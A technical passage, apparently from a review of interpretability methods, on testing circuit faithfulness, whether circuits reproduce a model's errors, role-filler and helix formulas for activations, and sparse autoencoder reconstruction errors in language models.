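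Zeros were much less reliable. The "greater-than" task is to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Among edited versions of the published circuit for this task, scoring with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher 53% of the time, with an average loss of 26 points. Geng and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the altered signals that the retained components receive. In 100 selected cases, restoring some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits corrected 96 of the rankings. Their standard for "better" also depends on resampling, so the study shows that two reasonable measures conflict but doesn't establish which circuit is the true mechanism.

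### Formal hypothesis tests

A faithfulness of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the question of how high a score should be with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the model on about half the inputs and worse on the rest.
- **Independence:** with the circuit knocked out, the remaining network's score on an input should be unrelated to the intact model's score.
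- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection added at random usually does.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small model passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

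A circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails the equivalence test, however small the difference. A circuit with large errors can still pass if the errors go in both directions. Passing the equivalence or independence test means that the data did not reject the hypothesis, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real failure.

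The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. In a similar comparison for necessity, using replacements from matched prompts, knocking out this circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore not a reliable measure of its quality by itself.

### Reproducing the model's errors

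Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to make the model fail. Since the circuit detects a repeated name, they inserted a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives away the milk. The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. But the model also makes mistakes on ordinary prompts, and a faithful circuit should make the same ones.

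Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often a circuit agrees with the model separately on prompts the model answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong. To agree on the second kind, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts, so a program that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

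They tested the manual circuit and circuits from three search algorithms. ACDC removes connections whose loss barely changes the output, EAP-IG ranks connections using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. The results under mean ablation were:

| Circuit | Normalized faithfulness | Correct choices matched | The same, at equal margins | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
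| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. Flipping a coin would reproduce half the errors, so all four circuits do worse than chance. They perform the task without explaining what the model does on it. The search algorithms were optimized to match the model's whole output distribution, with no explicit reward for right answers, so the choice of objective doesn't account for the gap. A high faithfulness score doesn't rule out the gap either, since the circuit with the highest score reproduces the fewest errors.

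The choice of replacement also matters here. With learned constants, the manual circuit matched nearly all of the correct choices but only 10% of the errors. With resampling, it matched 91% of the correct choices and 41% of the errors.

The model's top two logits may be close together when it makes an error, so that a small disturbance is enough to change its answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model answered correctly by a similar margin. With this matching, the fourth column of numbers in the table would be almost unchanged, while agreement on correct choices falls to the figures in the third. The gap for the EAP-IG circuit narrows from 57 to 40 points, but a large gap remains for every circuit.

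Margins explain more of the gap between matching correct choices and matching errors on multiple-choice science questions. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80% of the model's correct choices and 55% of its errors, but at equal margins it matched only 47% of the correct choices. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at equal margins for three circuit sizes.

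In the Python documentation task, a small transformer chooses the next argument name from 14 candidates and is wrong 35% of the time. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct choices, with a normalized faithfulness of only 0.65. Replacing the means with learned constants raised faithfulness to 1.04 and agreement on correct choices to about 90%, but lowered agreement on errors to 60%.

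But a small gap isn't always a good sign. For the manual circuit in the same task, switching from averages to resampling narrowed the gap from 41 to 8 points, mainly because agreement on correct choices dropped from 77% to 47%.

Making errors count for more in the circuit search helps only partly. On the harder science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the Gemma circuit were errors, but a circuit with 1% of the connections still matched only 54% of the model's errors, compared with 80% of its correct choices. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect-object task. Agreement on errors rose from 9% to 37%, while agreement on correct choices fell from 99% to 91%.

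### Restoring the omitted heads

To find out what the manual circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back. The search rewarded circuits for reproducing the model's errors and penalized them for agreeing less with the model on correct prompts and for each added component. It selected 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on correct choices fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

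Two controls make it unlikely that the gain came simply from a larger circuit or a general bias toward the wrong name. Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced 17–41% of the errors. Adding a constant to the wrong name's logit, with the same loss in correct choices, reproduced 20%. The extension also improved agreement on both errors and correct choices under resampling. Its loss in correct choices may be somewhat higher than 0.41 points, since it was 0.85 points on another 5,200 prompts.

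The researchers then traced the 137 newly reproduced errors. One prompt was "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which the model wrongly completes with "Courtney". The restored heads carry information about the object, here the bone, to the S-inhibition heads and change the signal that determines which name the name movers avoid. Copying only this changed signal into the original circuit reproduced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the object information with that from a prompt about a "snack" restored the right answer on 107. In 68 of these cases, holding the S-inhibition outputs fixed removed the correction, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads.

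Five first-layer heads make a smaller contribution by altering how the model represents the correct name. Copying these changes into the name movers' keys reproduced 35 of the errors. In both cases, heads already in the circuit produce the wrong answer using information that the circuit left out.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a good explanation must reproduce the model's errors, but that reproducing them is not enough. For a circuit in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, they fitted a fixed adjustment to the logit of each answer option on the harder science questions. Agreement with the model on errors rose from 39% to 63%, and agreement on correct choices also rose, even though the adjustment did not help explain how the model reaches its answers.

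## Computing activations from an explicit formula

A circuit test replaces the components outside the circuit, but the network still computes everything inside it. In a stricter test, the researcher writes the hypothesis as a formula that computes an activation from a description of the input, such as "the number 27" or "the letters C and A, in that order", and then replaces the real activation with the result. The formula has to specify the parts, how much of each to use, and how to combine them, so for a new input it uses no information from the activation it replaces.

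The formula contains constants that researchers set by fitting it to the network's real activations on other inputs. With enough constants, a formula can match almost any set of vectors. Replacing the real activations with computed ones may therefore succeed because the formula is flexible, not because it reflects how the network organizes information.

### Sums of role-filler products

To store a list of letters, a network needs to represent which letters occur and where. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do this with vectors, the tensor product representation. Each letter is a "filler" with a vector $f$, and each position is a "role" with a vector $r$. The product $f r^\top$ is a grid containing every number in $f$ multiplied by every number in $r$. The formula adds up the grids for all the letters:

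$$\hat h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

Here "vec" flattens the grid into a single list, and $W$ and $b$ convert that list into a vector the size of the network's activation.

Suppose the fillers A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles are $(1,0)$ for the first position and $(0,1)$ for the second. The sum for "CA" is $(3,1)$ and the sum for "AC" is $(1,3)$. Without roles, both sums would be 4. If $W$ turns $(p,q)$ into $(p+q,\;p-q)$, "CA" becomes $(4,2)$ and "AC" becomes $(4,-2)$. Neither number stores a letter by itself, but a later layer can recover the first letter as half the sum of the two numbers.

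McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested the formula on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. One half of each network, the encoder, compressed a list of up to six digits into a single vector. The other half, the decoder, produced the output from that vector alone. The test had four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, such as positions counted from the left.
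2. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring the formula as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
3. Replace the encoder with the formula, without any further training of the decoder.
4. Measure substitution accuracy, the share of new lists for which the decoder still gives the right output.

The networks were trained on four tasks. In the interleaving task, the network has to output digits alternately from the left and right ends of a list.

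| Task | Counted from left | Counted from right | Counted from both ends | Neighboring digits | Place in a tree | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 36% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

The best scheme depends on the task. Sorting doesn't require the original order, and a formula without positions did almost as well there as any other. The low scores matter too, because they show that the formula can fail. If a network counts positions from the left, for example, its encodings have to satisfy

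$$h(\text{QMZ}) - h(\text{QS}) + h(\text{VS}) = h(\text{VMZ})$$

and nothing in the design of a recurrent network guarantees that. The both-ends scheme is harder to interpret, because it contains each one-way scheme as a special case. Its success shows that the formula holds the information the decoder needs, but the network may store less than the formula allows.

None of the schemes worked for a network that read the list in both directions, though that network itself got only 83% of lists right. The formula also did less well on four existing sentence encoders. For one encoder, a natural language inference classifier gave the same answer for the real and computed vectors 76% of the time when the roles were positions in a syntax tree, and 58% when the formula used no positions. On other tasks, positions made little difference. McCoy and colleagues suggested that these encoders mostly store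 which words occur, with some incomplete information about structure.

Sometimes nobody can guess the roles in advance. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied a recurrent network that translates commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump. The network was 98.5% accurate, but the best role scheme written by hand had a substitution accuracy of only 44%. They trained a second network to assign each word one of 50 roles, or a blend of several, which raised substitution accuracy to 94.8%. With exactly one role per word and a refitted formula, it was 92.4%.

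Learned roles weaken the test because the network that assigns them could perform some of the computation that the formula is supposed to explain. Soulos and colleagues reduced this problem by writing a symbolic procedure that predicts the roles. They based it only on the training commands, and it predicted the roles in new commands as well as it did in the training commands.

They also used the formula to edit one part of an activation at a time. To change "CA" to "BA" in the two-letter example, we subtract the contribution of C in first position, $(3,3)$, and add that of B, $(2,2)$. The activation $(4,2)$ becomes $(3,1)$, which is the formula's encoding of "BA". In a real network, such an edit keeps whatever the formula doesn't capture, but the output should change as if the input had changed, and in the command task it did.

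### Role-filler formulas in language models

A transformer has a vector for every token, so it isn't obvious which one should represent a sentence. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) began with the vector at the final period, the first position where a language model has processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that network vectors computed from the formula instead. They did this for seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters.

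With sentences of varied structure, the computed vectors often worked better than the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the separate network reconstructed 71% of sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the computed ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the language model follows the formula imperfectly, and that the computed vectors lack the noise in the real ones. That is plausible, but because the computed vectors outperform the real ones, they aren't faithful copies. The experiment also doesn't show that the language model uses this structure, since a newly trained network reconstructed the sentences.

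In a second experiment, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS generate answers using the computed vectors. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They fitted one formula for each layer and task. At every layer, they then replaced the real vectors of all tokens that vary between prompts with computed ones. The instructions and worked examples kept their real vectors, which are the same in every prompt.

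In the most successful scheme, each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones. Each stored token's role combines its own place in the sentence with that of the token whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as stored at the object noun". Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the intact model's on all six tasks. But accuracy counts only right answers, and the computed vectors may not reproduce the mistakes GPT-OSS makes on 24% of the syllogisms.

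McCoy and colleagues also made 31 kinds of edits to real activations, and these edits had the predicted effect 90% of the time on average. In "-2 + 3 * -4", changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98% of the time. Other edits moved a word, for instance turning "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into a sentence about polite economists. Editing the vectors of a word's own token was nearly enough to replace the word. To move a word, they also had to edit its traces in later tokens, so these traces affect the model's behavior.

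The formula can replace one of the two runs in an interchange intervention. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used prompts in which a linguist or an actor sees a student, followed by the start of a passive sentence that the model should complete with the same person. They computed the difference between "linguist" and "actor" in the subject role and applied it to a real state, instead of copying a state from the other prompt. In the language model OLMo-2-13B, the effects differed from those of ordinary patching by only 0.001 on average. This is an easier test than full replacement because most of the state is real. At the last layer of the same model, the complete formula captured only 64% of the variance in the period's vector.

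### The addition helix

The fillers so far were separate symbols, each with its own fitted vector. When the fillers are numbers, the formula can be more compact because one equation can cover all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied problems of the form $a + b$, with both numbers between 0 and 99. They used three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-J solved 81% of the problems, Pythia-6.9B solved 77%, and Llama 3.1-8B solved 98%.

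In GPT-J, the state at a number's token partly increases in a straight line with the number and partly repeats at regular intervals. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns:

$$\hat h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \dots,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]$$

Each cosine–sine pair places the number on a circle, and increasing the number by $T$ moves it once around. Adding the linear term turns a circle into a helix. The full version uses four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 27 is at 252° on the circle with period 10, the same point as 7, 17 and 37, but it is at 97° on the circle with period 100, where those numbers are at different points.

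The periods 2, 5 and 10 came from a frequency analysis of GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 359. Period 2 disappeared when the researchers included one more number, so they treated the analysis as preliminary. They chose a period of 100 partly because our number system is decimal. The evidence for the formula therefore depends mostly on replacement tests.

To fit the matrix $C$, they reduced the states at each layer to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the states vary most. They then used linear regression to predict the reduced states from $B(a)$ and converted the result back to full size. For the test, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number, $a' + b$, inserted the computed state for $a$, and measured how much the logit of the answer $a + b$ rose.

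They compared the helix with copying the real state, keeping only its first nine principal components, using the circles without the linear term, and using a polynomial with nine terms. They did the same for five other numerical tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-J at the best layer for each method. It gives the rise in the logit for the real state, and the effect of each other method as a percentage of that rise:

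| Task | Real state (rise in logit) | Nine components | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| $a$ odd or even | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

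The helix came closer than the principal components to reproducing the real state's effect on addition. PCA is a demanding baseline because it takes its nine coefficients from the real state, and no other nine directions can rebuild the fitted states with less squared error. The helix is computed from the number alone and still has a larger effect, so it must preserve directions that matter more for addition than their share of the variance suggests.

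The helix is less successful for division, multiplication and the equation, where it falls short of PCA. For division, it does no better than the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the states may contain further structure that these tasks use. A researcher who had tested only addition and subtraction could have mistaken the helix for a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

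Removing the helix directions from the state tests whether the model needs them to add. In GPT-J, this harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state, although the formula has only nine terms and the state has 4,096 numbers. For comparison, removing nine other high-variance directions would show how easily addition breaks when the model loses any substantial part of the information about the number.

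They then looked for a representation of the answer. At the last token of the problem, a helix in $a + b$ had a larger effect at some layers than 27 principal components of the real state. They propose that the model rotates the representations of $a$ and $b$ to get that of $a + b$, like adding hours on a clock. The middle MLP layers seem to build the new helix, but they could not isolate the calculation, and the fit was weaker in Llama 3.1-8B. They also fitted similar periodic functions to the inputs of the 1% of GPT-J's neurons that matter most. When they used these computed inputs and fixed the other neurons at their averages, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

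The model's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 74% were off by exactly 10. Numbers that differ by 10 occupy the same point on three of the four circles and are only 36° apart on the fourth. Failing to carry a digit could also cause errors of 10, but answers 10 too low weren't significantly more common when the problem required a carry.

### Weekdays, bindings, tasks and counts

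Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, also found circular arrangements of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping entries of learned dictionaries. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The formula places day number $d$ at $(\cos 2\pi d/7,\; \sin 2\pi d/7)$ in a fitted plane. The researchers moved the state to the point for another day and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this had nearly as much effect as copying the whole state from a prompt about the other day. Seven points put few constraints on a fitted plane, so the intervention's success is stronger evidence than the neatness of the circle.

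Some formulas describe only how two states relate. After reading "Alice lives in the capital city of France. Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", a model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt propose that it adds a matching label to each pair:

$$h_{\text{person}} = f(\text{person}) + b_k, \qquad h_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + b'_k$$

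Alice and France share one label $k$, and Bob and Thailand share another. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences between labels by averaging over many contexts, then added them to real states. Exchanging the labels of either the two people or the two countries made the model answer as if the people had swapped countries. Exchanging both restored the original answers, as the formula predicts, and random vectors of the same length had no such effect. The double exchange is an especially useful test because two edits that merely disrupted the states would be unlikely to restore the right answers. They also found a multiple-choice task in which the model binds information differently.

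A failed reconstruction can also be informative. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a model many prompts, each containing several examples of a task such as giving antonyms, and averaged the output of each of a small set of attention heads over these prompts. The sum of these averages is a function vector. Adding it to the state on a new prompt makes the model perform the task without examples. When they passed function vectors through the model's output layer, the top words were often possible answers to the task, so the vector might be little more than a list of those words. To test this, they built new vectors that gave the same top words with the same probabilities. The new vectors were less effective than the originals, so the list of words leaves out part of what triggers the task.

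Other quantities follow curves that have no simple equation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks how many characters are in the current line, and its average states for successive counts trace a winding curve through about six dimensions. Replacing the part of a state in those dimensions with the average for another count changed the model's prediction of a line break. Because the inserted values are averages of the model's own states, this test can support the importance of the curve but doesn't show that its points can be computed from an equation.

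### Controls for flexible fitting

A close geometric fit is weak evidence for a formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 99, reduced to 50 dimensions, and it captured 99.7% of the variance. But when they added numbers by adding positions along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, compared with more than 80% for the model. Conversely, Zhang and McCoy's role-filler formula for a recurrent network that reverses lists captured only 83% of the variance but had a substitution accuracy of 100%.

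Comparing formulas with similar numbers of constants helps to show whether a formula fits because it has the right shape or only because it is flexible. The polynomial had as many terms as the helix but less than half the helix's effect on addition. McCoy and colleagues (2026) compared two schemes for representing word lists in language models. One defined roles by each word's position from both ends and required 12 roles, while the other defined them by the preceding word and required 301. No word occurred twice in a list, so both schemes contained enough information to recover the order, but the 12-role scheme consistently did better.

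**Shuffled inputs.** Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the helix after randomly shuffling which number went with which state. The shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on the model. Shuffling keeps the same states and the same number of constants, and removes only the relationship that the formula describes. With 100 numbers and eight useful terms (the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number), a shuffled fit should explain only about 8% of the variance by chance.

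**Held-out numbers.** A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still did better than PCA on the other 20%. In another check, a helix with a single circle was fitted to all the numbers that don't end in 3, and the states for 3, 13, 23 and so on fell roughly where the curve predicts. Both checks leave out numbers whose close neighbors are in the fitted data, so they test how well the formula fills small gaps. Leaving out a whole range, such as 60 to 79, would be a harder test. Extending the formula beyond 99 would probably fail, because GPT-J's states change abruptly at 100.

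**Mismatched edits.** An edit that works may not work for the proposed reason. When McCoy and colleagues moved an adjective in GPT-OSS, they might have changed only its place in the word order and not its grammatical role. They separated these possibilities with pairs of sentences such as:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

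In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth position to the eighth. But in the first sentence the word moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits changed only word order, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. Across eight kinds of edits, the matching edit succeeded at least 94% of the time, and the mismatched one between 0% and 61%. Grammatical structure therefore matters, although the higher success rates of some mismatched edits suggest that word order also contributes.

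**Held-out combinations.** If the filler and role vectors are long enough, fitting can turn the role-filler formula into a lookup table, with an unrelated vector for each combination of word and position. Ordinary test sets can't expose this. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two artificial networks, one whose encoder followed the role-filler formula and one whose encoder assigned a random vector to each combination. The fitted formula worked well for both when every combination had appeared during fitting. When they left some combinations out, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second.

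They then ran this test on trained networks. For example, they fitted the formula without any list that had C in third place, then tested it on such lists. The networks had seen these lists in training, so the test concerns how they organize their states and not whether they can handle new inputs. With $n$ new combinations, putting the missing letters in random positions would give the right answer once in $n!$ tries, or 50% of the time for two and 4% for four.

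The formula did much better than this for nearly all the networks that manipulate lists of letters and for the period vectors of all seven language models. Its success depended on the fitting method. In the three language models used for this comparison, ordinary fitting gave 0% accuracy on the period vectors when an example contained five new combinations. Adding a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs raised accuracy to between 86% and 90%. For their recurrent networks, Zhang and McCoy left out one combination at each position, and substitution accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%.

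For GPT-OSS, the formula generalized well on five of the six tasks, but not on arithmetic. On the examples that McCoy and colleagues used to choose the penalty strength, arithmetic accuracy with two new combinations was 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This could be noise, but the formula may also be acting partly as a lookup table for arithmetic. The high accuracy of the replacements and edits on that task doesn't rule this out, because the formulas behind them were fitted without deliberately withholding any combinations.

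## Composing activations from sparse autoencoder features

To write a formula for an activation, a researcher has to name its parts in advance, such as positions in a list or the period of a circle. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its parts from the activations, without labels. Researchers then read the texts that activate each part to infer what it might represent.

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of strengths that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation. For an activation $x$, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

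$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here $b$ is a learned constant vector. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes the strength of one latent, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between $x$ and $\hat x$. Earlier SAEs have no fixed $k$, and their training instead penalizes the sum of the strengths, which also makes the active strengths too small.

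Suppose a dictionary has the three directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the encoder uses the same directions, and $b$ is zero. For the activation $(3, 4.2)$, the strengths are 3, 4.2 and 5.16. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only the largest, 5.16, and the decoder returns $5.16 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, or about $(3.10, 4.13)$. The reconstruction error is about $(-0.10, 0.07)$.

A sparse autoencoder makes two tests possible. In substitution, the experimenter encodes a real activation, decodes it, and replaces the original with the result to test whether the dictionary can rebuild what the network computed. Composition tests whether later layers can use a sum of latents. The experimenter chooses the latents and their strengths, then decodes them into an activation that the network may never have computed on any input.

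### The cost of substitution

A reconstruction can score high on loss recovered and still make the model much worse if the baseline is a harsh ablation. If a language model has a loss of 3.0 and zeroing its residual stream raises the loss to 13.0, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.5 scores 95%. But a 0.5 increase in loss means that the probability the model gives the actual next token falls to about 61% of what it was, as a geometric average over tokens. In tests by Delisle and Tan, the losses of Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-1.4B on the same text differed by only 0.22. In a model like these, an SAE that recovers "95%" could therefore raise the loss by more than twice as much as a fivefold increase in model size lowers it.

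Gao and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations. They preferred to measure the training compute a model would need to match GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction inserted, which was 10% of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* lists this as a limitation and suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may require billions or trillions of latents.

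GPT-4 dates from 2023. In 2026, Delisle and Tan inserted reconstructions into nine open models and measured increases in loss between 0.08 and 0.24. These are some of their results for standard SAEs:

| Model | Loss of the intact model | Increase with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.08 |
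| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.09 |

Related models of different sizes give a rough scale for these figures, which are not compute equivalents. With the reconstruction inserted, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.20, slightly worse than the intact Pythia-1.4B. Gemma-2-9B loses about a third of its advantage over Gemma-2-2B.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the error falls predictably as they use more compute to train the SAE, and that a curve that levels off above zero fits their results much better than one that falls to zero. For GPT-4, the fitted curve levels off at about 9% of the variance. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse list of directions can't capture efficiently.

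A perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the hypothesized parts are correct either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reach zero error with one active latent by having a separate entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table with no structure.

### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

If an SAE keeps what the network uses and drops the rest, its errors should have little effect on the model's predictions for their size. In early 2024, however, Wes Gurnee reported that in GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the predictions more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replicated the result but argued that the random points were too easy a comparison.

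The random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation lay in 20 of the 768 directions, a random error would have, on average, only 2.6% of its squared length in those 20. Most of the error would lie in directions where activations hardly vary, and the later layers would probably respond little to differences there.

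Lee and Heimersheim therefore took the difference between two activations unrelated to the one under test and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. If activations are sums of feature directions, such a difference is a mixture of those directions. They did this with pairs of real activations and with pairs of random vectors that had the same mean and covariance as real ones. Both kinds of error did about as much damage as the SAE's, although the match varied considerably between layers. At layer 6, the match was close for SAEs with very different numbers of active latents.

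This removes the puzzle of why SAE errors were so bad, but it is not a strong result for SAEs. An SAE whose errors change the output as much as typical changes of the same size still discards things the model uses. End-to-end SAEs do better in this respect. They learn to preserve the model's final output instead of the activation, and their squared errors are large but change the output little. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error directions of these SAEs, the output changed little up to a distance of about 50 and then changed sharply.

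However, individual latents of end-to-end SAEs did not influence the output more than those of ordinary SAEs. At similar sparsity, moving an activation along a latent from the basic end-to-end type changed the output less than moving it along one from an ordinary SAE. It seems that an SAE can preserve the output as a whole without finding directions to which the model is more sensitive.

### Structure in the error

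Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what SAEs leave out. They studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, and split each error into two parts:

$$x - \hat x = Bx + e_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

$B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the real activation $x$. If an SAE always returned an activation 10% too small, the error would be $0.1x$ and entirely linear. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too small, but this accounts for only part of the linear error, because the predicted errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activations, where 1 would mean the same direction.

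Depending on the SAE, the linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs fail to learn whole regions of the activation space. The squared length of the error was even more predictable, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70–95% of its variance. Large and small SAEs had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of increasing width with the same number of active latents. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the total error fell with width but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant, so the extra latents seem to have reduced only the linear part. At other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat. A better search for the latents to use on each activation lowered the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

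To see whether the nonlinear error consists of features that a larger SAE would eventually find, they trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The first left 54% of the variance in its part unexplained, and the second left 59%. The latents for the nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, as measured by how well a written description predicted when they were active. Both differences fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but they are small.

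Adding back either the linear part, $Bx$, or the nonlinear part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise. But adding back $Bx$ doesn't explain the activation, because $Bx$ is computed from the real activation using a large matrix that nobody has interpreted.

### A comparison with hand-labeled features

General loss figures can't show how good a dictionary could be for a particular task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference dictionary for the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. They described each prompt by the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of the two comes first, and rebuilt the output $a$ of an attention head as

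$$\hat a = \bar a + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{giver}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Let $\bar a$ be the average output over all prompts. The part for "Mary is the recipient" is the average output on prompts where Mary is the recipient, minus $\bar a$. Every part has a fixed size, so $\hat a$ depends only on the description of the prompt.

Makelov and colleagues ran three tests on groups of heads from the published circuit:

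- **Sufficiency.** Insert $\hat a$ and measure how much of the normal logit difference, about 3.3, remains.
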